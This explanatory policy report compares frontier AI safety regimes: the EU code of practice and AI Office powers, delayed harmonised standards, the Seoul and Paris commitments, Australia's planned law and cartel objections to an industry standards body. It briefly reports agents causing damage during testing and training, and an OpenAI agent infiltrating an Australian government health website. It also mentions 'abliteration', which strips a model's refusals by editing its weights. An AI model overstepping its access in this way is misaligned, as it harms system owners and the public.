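The number of signatures is a poor measure of safety, because many of the signatories don't build frontier models. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers worldwide. The code has done well among that smaller group. xAI has signed the safety chapter, and five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have signed the whole code. No voluntary American arrangement with comparably detailed duties covers as many frontier developers.

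The small group may grow. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed this threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust the threshold. Otherwise, the AI Office would have to spread its staff over many models that are far from the frontier.

The main benefit of signing the code is that a company faces fewer questions from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, the Office concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments. A developer that hasn't signed has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is therefore hard to avoid entirely, and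 even Meta, which hasn't signed, may end up comparing its measures with it.

Signatories also have a Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. It is probably the most useful forum in Brussels for companies with a common agenda. They could propose a shared format for test reports there and learn whether the AI Office would accept it, without waiting for a new standard.

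The protection is limited, though, because following the code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its opening pages. A developer could keep every commitment and still face an order to do more. This suits a field in which nobody is yet sure which tests work, even if it may seem unfair to the developer. If a test turns out to miss a serious danger, the AI Office can ask for a better one without first overcoming a legal presumption in the developer's favour.

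The code may be most vulnerable when it is next revised. The AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each new version. They can decline, and they can withdraw from the present version at any time. Since the Commission has lost the power to give a code general validity, experts who want a stricter text will have to consider which companies might refuse to sign or withdraw.

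### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could do little to a developer that broke the rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information, access models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027.

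By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to tell how strictly it will use them or what it will do if a signatory follows the code and still releases a dangerous model. Until such a case arises, companies can only guess how much signing the code protects them.

The EU also strengthened the AI Office just before the powers took effect. Under the July 2026 regulation, the office supervises most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It can inspect company premises, appoint outside experts and charge a company daily penalties until it cooperates. A company under investigation can write and offer its own commitments, which the AI Office can make legally binding on that company alone.

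How well this works will depend on the AI Office's staff. The experts behind the safety chapter wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to recruit as actively as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff unusually well for a government body. They also worried that nobody at the Office had time to follow frontier AI developments.

### The late standards

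Work on harmonised standards has gone much more slowly than work on the code. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards under the Act, and they gave the job to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, counted ten subjects in the request: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

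In 2024 the Centre found that the committee was already behind, because members had trouble agreeing on which standards to write and what each should cover. Company experts do much of this work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, EU officials attend the meetings to keep the texts in line with the Act but don't draft them.

In June 2024, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* noted a dispute over how closely the European standards should follow those of ISO and IEC. Using the international texts would save time and help companies that sell in several markets. But a standard as flexible as ISO/IEC 42001 may not suit a law meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

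The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. That May, the Commission was still waiting for the first harmonised standards. It could have prepared common specifications instead, but MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers they weren't considering it. In July the EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

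The regulation that postponed them gives late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Making a law wait for a standard creates an awkward incentive, because the people who write the standard can delay the law by disagreeing with one another, even if they don't intend to. A government that waits for an industry text on frontier safety could end up in the same position, unless it sets a date after which it will act without one.

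The rules for frontier models avoided this problem because the code was ready in time. The code took nine months, while JTC 21 had worked for about three years by the spring of 2026 without having a standard cited in the Official Journal. This comparison makes the code's process look somewhat better than it was, because the small group of appointed experts who wrote the code didn't need national delegations to agree, and their text has less legal effect.

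The Commission has apparently never asked for a harmonised standard on frontier models. The ten subjects correspond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The July 2026 regulation requires a further request, but that also concerns high-risk systems and how their rules fit with existing product law. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as an interim measure. Without a request, nobody has started work on the standard that is supposed to replace it.

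### Why can't the EU adopt an outside text?

The European Commission can cite a standard only if it has first requested it, so a group of AI developers can't gain the presumption of conformity by submitting a finished document. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help to explain why the Commission is careful about what it cites.

The first, *James Elliott* (2016), began when a construction company sued its supplier over crushed stone that had swelled under a youth centre in Dublin and cracked the floor. The Irish courts had to decide what a harmonised standard required of such stone. The Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard, even though a private organisation had written it, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference.

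*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. The Court ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards because they were part of EU law.

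Citing an outside text makes it law, so judges can interpret it in ways its writers never intended and any citizen can ask to see it. The Commission has to know what is in the text. A consortium that sells its standards would also risk losing that income. The Appia Foundation would at least avoid this problem, since it promises to publish its specifications.

For frontier models, the 2024 judgment causes a more serious problem, because some tests have to stay secret. A court might accept public security as a reason to withhold part of a standard, but it would be unwise to rely on that. It would be safer to describe the method in the standard and leave the questions with the evaluators. The standard could specify who may run the test, how many attempts the model gets and how to score the answers, all of which would be safe to publish.

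Companies still have several ways to get their work into European rules. They can take a draft to ISO and IEC, whose resulting standard CEN and CENELEC may then adopt. Signatories of the code may also be able to rely directly on international standards that cover its provisions, and the AI Office is supposed to review the code in light of new standards. The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would open the system further to outside specifications. In the meantime, the quickest way for companies to influence the rules is to publish a good method, use it, and persuade the AI Office that it represents the state of the art.

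### One rule in both systems

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, wants to release a new model in the United States and the EU. Industry bodies and regulators in both places have the same idea for a rule, that outside experts must test a model before release. The rule's effect on Alder depends on who has adopted it.

| | US industry body | EU code of practice | EU harmonised standard (hypothetical) |
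|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Members | Signatories | Nobody, though any developer may |
| If Alder complies | It keeps its membership and good name | It has a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act | The authorities presume that it meets the duties covered |
| If Alder skips the test | It faces whatever penalty the body has set | The AI Office may investigate | It must show that it meets the Act in another way |
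| If the test misses a danger | No government is bound by the result | The AI Office can ask for more | The AI Office must first rebut the presumption |

In the United States, the rule would be a promise to other companies. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could exclude Alder for breaking it, if the founders agree on such a penalty, but Alder could keep selling its model. The government might accuse Alder of deceiving customers if it had claimed to follow the rule, but could not fine it just for skipping the test. This would change if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the bill that would require large developers to retain a licensed verifier.

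Alder would find the European code more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess the model unless Alder can show that it is as safe as one already proven safe, or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get enough access to do the work properly, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement matters because outside evaluators often get too little access to test a model rigorously.

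Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't require outside evaluators, so the code goes further than the law. If Alder signed the code and then skipped the test, the AI Office would have good reason to investigate, but it could fine Alder only for breaching the Act. A developer that never signed could argue that its own staff had tested the model well enough, and the AI Office would have to examine their work to decide whether it agreed.

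The exception for missing evaluators could become a large loophole, because few organisations can test for both hacking and biological weapons. An American industry body could help the EU by certifying evaluators and publishing their names, which would make it much harder for Alder to claim that it had looked for an evaluator and found none. The AI Office would still want to check that the certificates were reliable.

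Under a harmonised standard, Alder could choose not to use outside testers and prove its compliance some other way. If it followed the standard, however, it would be in a much stronger legal position than under the code, even though researchers revise these tests every few months. For example, the evaluators might test for attacks on banks and find nothing, and a researcher might later show that the model can disable hospital networks. The AI Office could treat the testing as insufficient under the code, but under the standard it would have to show why a developer that did everything the text required had still broken the law, and the Commission might have to restrict the standard for everyone.

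### Where one test report could serve all three

Alder could still avoid paying for the same test three times. The report would have to include the usual record of how the evaluators ran the test, along with their qualifications, who paid them, how much access they had and anything they could not check. An American body and the AI Office have little reason to want these facts in different forms. Since the code demands broad access and covers four dangers, Alder would do best to test to the European requirements and reuse the results at home.

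METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a similar document for safety frameworks. Written for an imaginary developer, it draws mainly on the EU code, but also on California's law on frontier models and on features that companies' own policies share. If one framework can address a European code and an American state law, one test report probably can too. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share models up to 30 days before release, and the AI Office expects its Model Report before the model reaches the market, so tests in the final month could provide results for both.

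The United States and the EU also have a place to agree on the form, because both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that works on how to test AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans to present such work to Washington as cybersecurity or catastrophic risk, because "AI safety" has become politically contentious there.

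Some test results can't be shared with the EU in any form. If CAISI uses classified information to test whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, it can't give the AI Office the details. The AI Office would then have to trust the American agency without seeing them, or ask Alder to pay for a second test.

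## What became of AI safety commitments that several governments endorsed?

Since 2023, AI developers have backed four joint texts under which they should test their models for serious dangers and disclose at least some of the results. None of the texts is legally binding. The White House negotiated the first alone, as a baseline that other governments could copy, and groups of governments supported the other three.

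| | White House commitments, 2023 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments behind it | United States | G7 countries and the EU | UK and South Korea, as hosts | At least six, including France and Canada |
| Companies | 16 | No list of signatories | 20 | Nine or ten |
| Reporting duty | Public reports on major new models | Voluntary reports through the OECD | A published safety framework by February 2025 | Non-sensitive test results, with no date |
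| Record | Just over half marks on public evidence | Reports that are hard to compare | Twelve frameworks, at least one of which later became weaker | Too recent to judge |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to have internal and external testers look for dangerous flaws in a model before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly what new models could and couldn't do. They meant to keep these promises until regulation covered much the same issues.

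No agency checked whether the companies kept their commitments, but a group of academics tried to two years later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was slightly above 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

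A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same mark as one that leaves them exposed, and security staff have good reasons not to describe their defences. A company can also earn a point for publishing a policy that its engineers ignore. The average is also hard to interpret because the commitments on testing and reporting applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in 2023, and signatories such as Adobe and Palantir were never likely to build one.

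Even so, the weak score on security is a fair criticism of the commitments themselves, because they didn't call for outside audits. An auditor could have confirmed a company's defences without publishing the details. The researchers wanted companies to disclose how they meet each promise in a form that others can verify. The White House accord of September 2026 does call for an external auditor, but it doesn't specify what the auditor should measure.

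### The Hiroshima code

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Most of its eleven points are close to the White House commitments. It also asks developers to help write international technical standards and to adopt them where appropriate. Of the four texts, it is the only one that the United States and the EU both adopted directly, so it comes closest to a transatlantic endorsement of common AI safety practices.

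At first a company could support the code just by saying so. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting system in which organisations answer questions on subjects such as how they identify risks and secure their systems, and who is responsible for safety. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them. About twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies Fujitsu and NTT.

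Readers can compare these reports by topic but not by result. Developers can answer the questions with descriptions, so one may explain its method for finding risks while another answers the same question by listing the teams involved. Developers do not have to give test scores, the number of incidents or the level of risk they would refuse to accept. The range of participants also makes comparison harder, because a telephone company that uses AI in customer service has little to report about biological weapons.

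The OECD's form was still an advance on the White House commitments, which left each company to decide where and how to report. But governments haven't given it much political support. They updated the reporting framework in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers, but the texts G7 leaders issued at Évian, France, a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

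### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state when a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if its safeguards couldn't keep the risks below the threshold.

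Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first and four joined later. The twenty included Google and Meta, three Chinese developers, and companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada. No later text on frontier safety has been signed by such a wide range of developers.

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies kept the promise to publish a safety framework. Several did so only in the last days before the Paris summit, and xAI's framework was still marked as a draft. The deadline probably helped, since companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published no comparable policy before Seoul. But companies that missed it faced no penalty, and the hosts of the Paris summit showed little interest in the results. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes how participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on company safety frameworks in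 hotels around the city because the official programme left almost no room for discussing risk.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little the signatories had agreed about what counts as a breach. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency. Google said it was honouring them. Neither the British nor the South Korean government had a procedure for deciding who was right, and the dispute faded.

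The most important promise, to hold back a model that a company can't make safe enough, has fared worse. Anthropic had the clearest version until February 2026, when it dropped its general pledge to pause. Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. The text lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can stay within its thresholds by changing them, and Anthropic still publishes a framework and an analysis of its risks. But Anthropic was able to replace a commitment to stop, which governments had welcomed, with a commitment to explain itself, without asking any of those governments.

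This result fits the prisoner's dilemma. A company gives up little by publishing a framework, but holding back a profitable model helps rivals that no government had offered to restrain.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The meeting followed up the June talks in Évian between G7 leaders and AI executives, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said after those talks that "the consensus was we need something", SecurityWeek reports.

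The Call comes closer than any earlier text to a request for a common standards agenda. Its first commitment is a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and testing methods. The table lists the main promises and the words that limit them, using the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

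| Subject | What the text promises | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management | It builds on existing frameworks and names nobody to write the standards |
| Independent testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders | Only where appropriate and proportionate, and consistent with existing arrangements |
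| Published results | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | It doesn't say who decides what is sensitive |
| Incident warnings | Signatories are committed to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents | They will only explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to pause or shut down models, including during training and internal use | It covers only operations within the developer's control |
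| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Concerns must be about systemic risks and rest on reasonable grounds |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | It does not commit them to a particular rule |

The promise on shutdown is the most specific one that developers made. It responds to several incidents in 2026 in which agents did damage while a developer was still testing or training them. A commitment that began only at release would not have covered those incidents. But a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The Call acknowledges a related danger, "abliteration", which means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers agree only that this risk matters and that the benefits of open models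 should be preserved.

The promise on independent testing is weaker than what some of the same companies had already accepted. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to use outside evaluators unless they can justify an exception. Under the Paris text, a developer could decline a test it thought inappropriate without telling anyone why.

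The repository could include test protocols and the results of stress tests. The published results would probably be the most useful part for outsiders. Researchers could see whether two laboratories had tested a model in the same way, which they often can't do now, and a small country could use a test it had no money to develop. Developers will want to keep anything embarrassing out of the repository, so the definition of "sensitive" may matter more than the format.

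The second commitment matters most for companies with a common agenda. Signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government can establish a standard by writing it or having it written, or it can recognise one that companies drafted. The Call therefore allows industry standards, as long as a public authority has accepted them first. Each country decides which standards to accept, so six governments could recognise six different ones and all meet the commitment.

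Three official copies of the text differ on whether verification is among the areas that need immediate results. The French presidency's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch copy include it, but the Canadian copy does not. The drafters may have added the word late, but none of the copies contains a procedure for verifying anything.

### Who signed it?

Official lists of the signatories differ. The table compares the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with the Dutch government's page from the following day.

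| | On both lists | On one list only |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom (Dutch list) |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI (Canadian list) |
| Civil society and research groups | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI (Canadian list) |

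Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom certainly took part in the meeting. The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight visiting governments that ABC Color names, so the Dutch officials may have copied a list of participants. They may also have recorded later signatures, since the Call remains open. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six governments and ten companies on the evening after the Dutch page appeared, and six governments is the safer figure. The seven companies mentioned in some reports are those whose executives attended.

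The absences matter more than this discrepancy. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta didn't sign either, though both sent people to Évian. Amazon and xAI are also missing from the lists. Only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed, and only five of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments did.

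Half of the ten companies are new to this kind of pledge, but most of the newcomers are far from the frontier on dangerous capabilities. Black Forest Labs is known for generating images and Synthesia for videos of artificial presenters, while Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. Their support is welcome, since Hugging Face in particular could act on altered copies of open models. But it makes the Call look broader than it is, because a test for biological weapons, for example, would mostly concern a handful of the signatories.

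Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) notes that the list of participants also included no official EU representative, despite the EU's part in setting common rules. This absence matters because Finland, France and the Netherlands promised oversight by competent authorities, but the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models there. Three of the six governments that signed the text on frontier models therefore can't enforce its main provisions by themselves.

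The Commission's absence means that companies can't claim European endorsement of the Call, and Bessent's attendance isn't enough for them to claim American endorsement either. The Commission doesn't necessarily object to the contents, most of which its own code already covers in more detail.

### Does the Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it does. Her article points to the lack of shared limits on risk, which CeSIA has been working on. In September 2025 it helped launch an international appeal for "red lines", capabilities or uses of AI that no developer should be allowed to pursue. In a later funding proposal on Manifund, it said it wanted to harmonise the leading developers' risk thresholds and then turn them into binding international agreements.

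The criticism is accurate, because the Call has no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The missing limits are arguably more serious, because a common format for results doesn't determine which results should stop a release.

Macron came closest to a reply in an interview published on the day of the meeting. He said that France would promote European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same, which he called the start of regulation for frontier AI (Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026)). On this view, it would be unfair to judge the Call as though it were a law. A text with common thresholds would also have had fewer signatures, since even the Frontier Model Forum's members haven't agreed on any.

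That defence would be stronger if the Call set a date for the next step. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, and several companies published because of it. The Call sets none for the common format or the repository, so a signatory that does nothing in 2027 will not count as behind the others.

### The network of government institutes

If the Paris text gives anyone the job of making tests comparable, it is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Governments agreed to form the network at the Seoul summit, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it took its present name, which leaves out the word "safety".

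Its most practical work has been joint testing, in which institutes in several countries run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. Differences often come from details of the method, such as how a question is translated or how a tester scores an incomplete answer. The first exercise used an open model from Meta and covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. A later one tested agents, including on cybersecurity. Ten governments could work on these subjects together because they are less sensitive than biological weapons, but this also limits what can be learned from the exercises about the most dangerous abilities.

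The network matters here mainly because it includes the European Commission and the United States, neither of which signed the Paris Call. They could use the network to agree on a format for test reports without signing Macron's text. Most of the governments that signed were not founding members of the network and have less testing experience to contribute.

The network is not a standards body. It can't require a developer to hand over a model or a government to accept a result, and the Call merely recognises the role it *can* play. Officials who agree on a method at a technical meeting still have to persuade regulators at home to use it. The Trade and Technology Council similarly agreed on a shared list of AI terms but went little further.

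### Britain's plans for the G20

The British government wants to continue this work in the G20, a larger forum that brings together the largest economies, including the United States, China and the EU. At the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. He also said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with international standards as one of the aims, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

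The National reports that the government hopes to use the presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and that Burnham planned to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December. A coalition and a G20 agreement are different plans. A G20 text would need the agreement of Washington and Beijing, and would probably be vague. A coalition could agree on stricter standards among fewer countries, but if it included roughly the same governments as in Paris, it would again leave out the places where most frontier developers are based. Britain's best argument for leading either effort is that its institute has more experience testing frontier models than most governments do.

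A second British initiative is more about ethics than standards. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of a meeting he held in September at Dumfries House, one of his properties in Scotland. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch. One principle reads: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms."

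Few people would object to that sentence, but a court would have to know what is proportionate and what was foreseeable before applying it. The National describes the principles as industry-backed and says they are not designed to shape a future regulatory system. They did bring Google DeepMind and Amazon together with the Paris signatories at a royal reception, but attendance is very weak evidence that companies will accept a common standard. Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and no longer in charge of Google's AI work, supported the principles because he thought technologists alone shouldn't settle such questions.

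### Australia decides to legislate

Australia chose a different course the day after the Paris Call. On 10 November its government announced that it would pass a law on frontier AI, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties for companies that want to operate in the country:

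- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

Most of this list resembles the Seoul or Paris commitments, but companies would no longer choose whether to take part. Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call, would have to comply if they wanted to offer frontier models to Australians.

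The Australian government had a domestic reason to act. One of OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. A review published on the day of the announcement made 18 recommendations, including one to consider compulsory incident reports with fixed deadlines. OpenAI had promised in Paris only the day before to share timely information about such incidents, but the government evidently didn't think a voluntary promise was enough.

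Under compulsory reporting, a company that expects punishment may look less hard for problems or describe them as narrowly as it can. A parliamentary committee therefore recommended limiting how the authorities could use information against a company that volunteered it. The government has agreed to explore similar protections, but it didn't promise any in the announcement. If the protections are too generous, a careless developer could avoid penalties by reporting its own failures promptly.

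The Australian government also hasn't published a draft law or a starting date, or said which companies or models the law would cover. If it used the amount of computation in training as its measure, as the EU does, the two laws would apply to many of the same models. If it used revenue instead, the European law might cover a small company with a dangerous model that the Australian law didn't.

### Common standards or national rules?

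So far, joint texts have spread similar duties among companies and governments without producing common standards. The clearest case is the Seoul commitments, which encouraged developers to write safety frameworks. The EU, California and New York then built separate laws on those frameworks, so developers now face similar duties in each place, but with different deadlines, definitions and regulators.

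The joint texts may have influenced these laws less than the order of events suggests. Australia's six duties all reflect advice that the parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister on 12 October, four weeks before the Paris meeting, and the health website incident gave the government a separate, strong reason to act. Governments that face the same incidents and read the same company policies could write similar rules without signing a joint text.

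The governments in Paris did not all want common rules. Macron wanted other countries to follow European regulation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could supervise models differently, according to Libnanews. Her position is closer than Macron's to what the Call's wording allows, and it resembles the modest version of "approved once, accepted everywhere".

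The number of texts to keep consistent is also growing. The Paris Call cites the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting, a session of the UN Security Council and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The last is probably the appeal for stronger human supervision that leaders from more than twenty countries made on 21 September 2026. France did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. A company can support whichever text requires the least of it and still truthfully say that it works with governments on safety.

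Countries can keep separate laws and still share standards if their laws leave room for them. Australia's planned law would require companies to respond to updated standards, and its AI Safety Institute would advise the regulator as global standards evolve. If the network of institutes agreed on a format for test reports, and the companies in the planned American standards authority adopted it, Australia's regulator could decide to accept that format, and the EU's AI Office could accept it under the code of practice. Each would still decide how much risk a reported result represents, so a model could be lawful in Australia but not in the EU.

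## Who is left out, and does competition law allow it?

If regulators in several countries accept a common way of testing models, whoever writes it will decide how every other developer proves that its models are safe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely to write it, through the standards authority they plan to set up. Some of their competitors call this a cartel. Whether it would legally be one depends mainly on what the companies agree to do. An agreement on how to test models is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down development.

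### The charge of a cartel

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez accepts that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to a few dominant companies writing safety rules for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He calls this "a wolf in sheep's clothing, a cartel by any other name". He made the charge on 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow its progress.

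Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975, he writes, the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three credit-rating firms for its capital rules but never published criteria for joining them, and 25 years later there were still only three. The firms later gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages. Gomez objects to the firms' fees, as Nguyen and colleagues do, but adds that the regulator itself had kept competitors out. His second precedent is from 1985, when European car makers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

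Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. His position has been fairly consistent, though. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports his view that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Two months later, Cohere joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the Paris Call, which governments had also signed.

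The heads of Meta and Nvidia object more to the slowdown itself than to who would run it. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg thinks laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. Jensen Huang dismissed warnings of human extinction as unscientific and opposed new rules, but said that a laboratory that cannot contain its experiments should shut down. Nvidia's chips run most AI systems, so slower AI development could reduce its sales.

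Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, worry more about the cost of testing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only wealthy, established companies could bear the burden of new rules. If testing and auditing one model cost every developer $10 million, that would be 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million. A developer that gives its model away may have little revenue.

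Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Huang organised a letter supporting open models in July, and that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it. But a company that signed could still vote for a test that small developers can't afford.

The companies that set a threshold can affect when their rivals may release a model. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a test designed to stop dangerous models can stop competitive ones too. Suppose the authority's founders all use the same safeguard and a newcomer uses a different one that works just as well. If the standard requires the founders' safeguard by name, the newcomer must rebuild its product for no gain in safety.

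### How good is the companies' reply?

The companies' main reply is that most developers would never have to take the tests. TechCentral reports that Demis Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups and academic systems and include open-source representatives on the board. Developers based anywhere could take part if they had a sufficiently capable model. Hassabis expects companies to want the label "frontier" because it would be prestigious.

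This answers the complaint about small companies fairly well, since a start-up whose model is years behind the frontier would pay nothing. It is less reassuring for a start-up that is catching up, because its costs would begin just as it became a serious competitor. The companies it was about to challenge would also have written the benchmarks that determine when those costs begin.

Treating open and closed models equally is difficult. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so there is good reason to test open models at least as carefully as closed ones, but open-model developers may be less able to pay. Charging them less for the test would be better than lowering the standard.

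Exempting small companies doesn't help the countries that use frontier models but don't build them. TechCentral notes that no African government would have a say in the body Hassabis has proposed, although its decisions would affect which models reach African markets.

### Who usually gets their way in private standards?

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of companies in the United States and Europe to compare product standards at ISO and IEC with international accounting standards. They found that a country's economic power did not reliably predict whose preferences prevailed. How well its domestic institutions fitted the international body mattered more.

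ISO and IEC have one member for each country. European countries mostly have a single, well-organised national standards body, which can tell companies early about new work and present a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often heard about a proposal later and had more trouble presenting a common position. In accounting, where the United States had one strong standard-setter and Europe had many, the Americans had the advantage.

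These findings suggest one reason American AI companies might prefer to write standards in their own forum. They also suggest that taking the text to ISO afterwards would mean giving up some control. But the book long predates today's AI industry, and a large technology company can now join several national delegations through its local offices.

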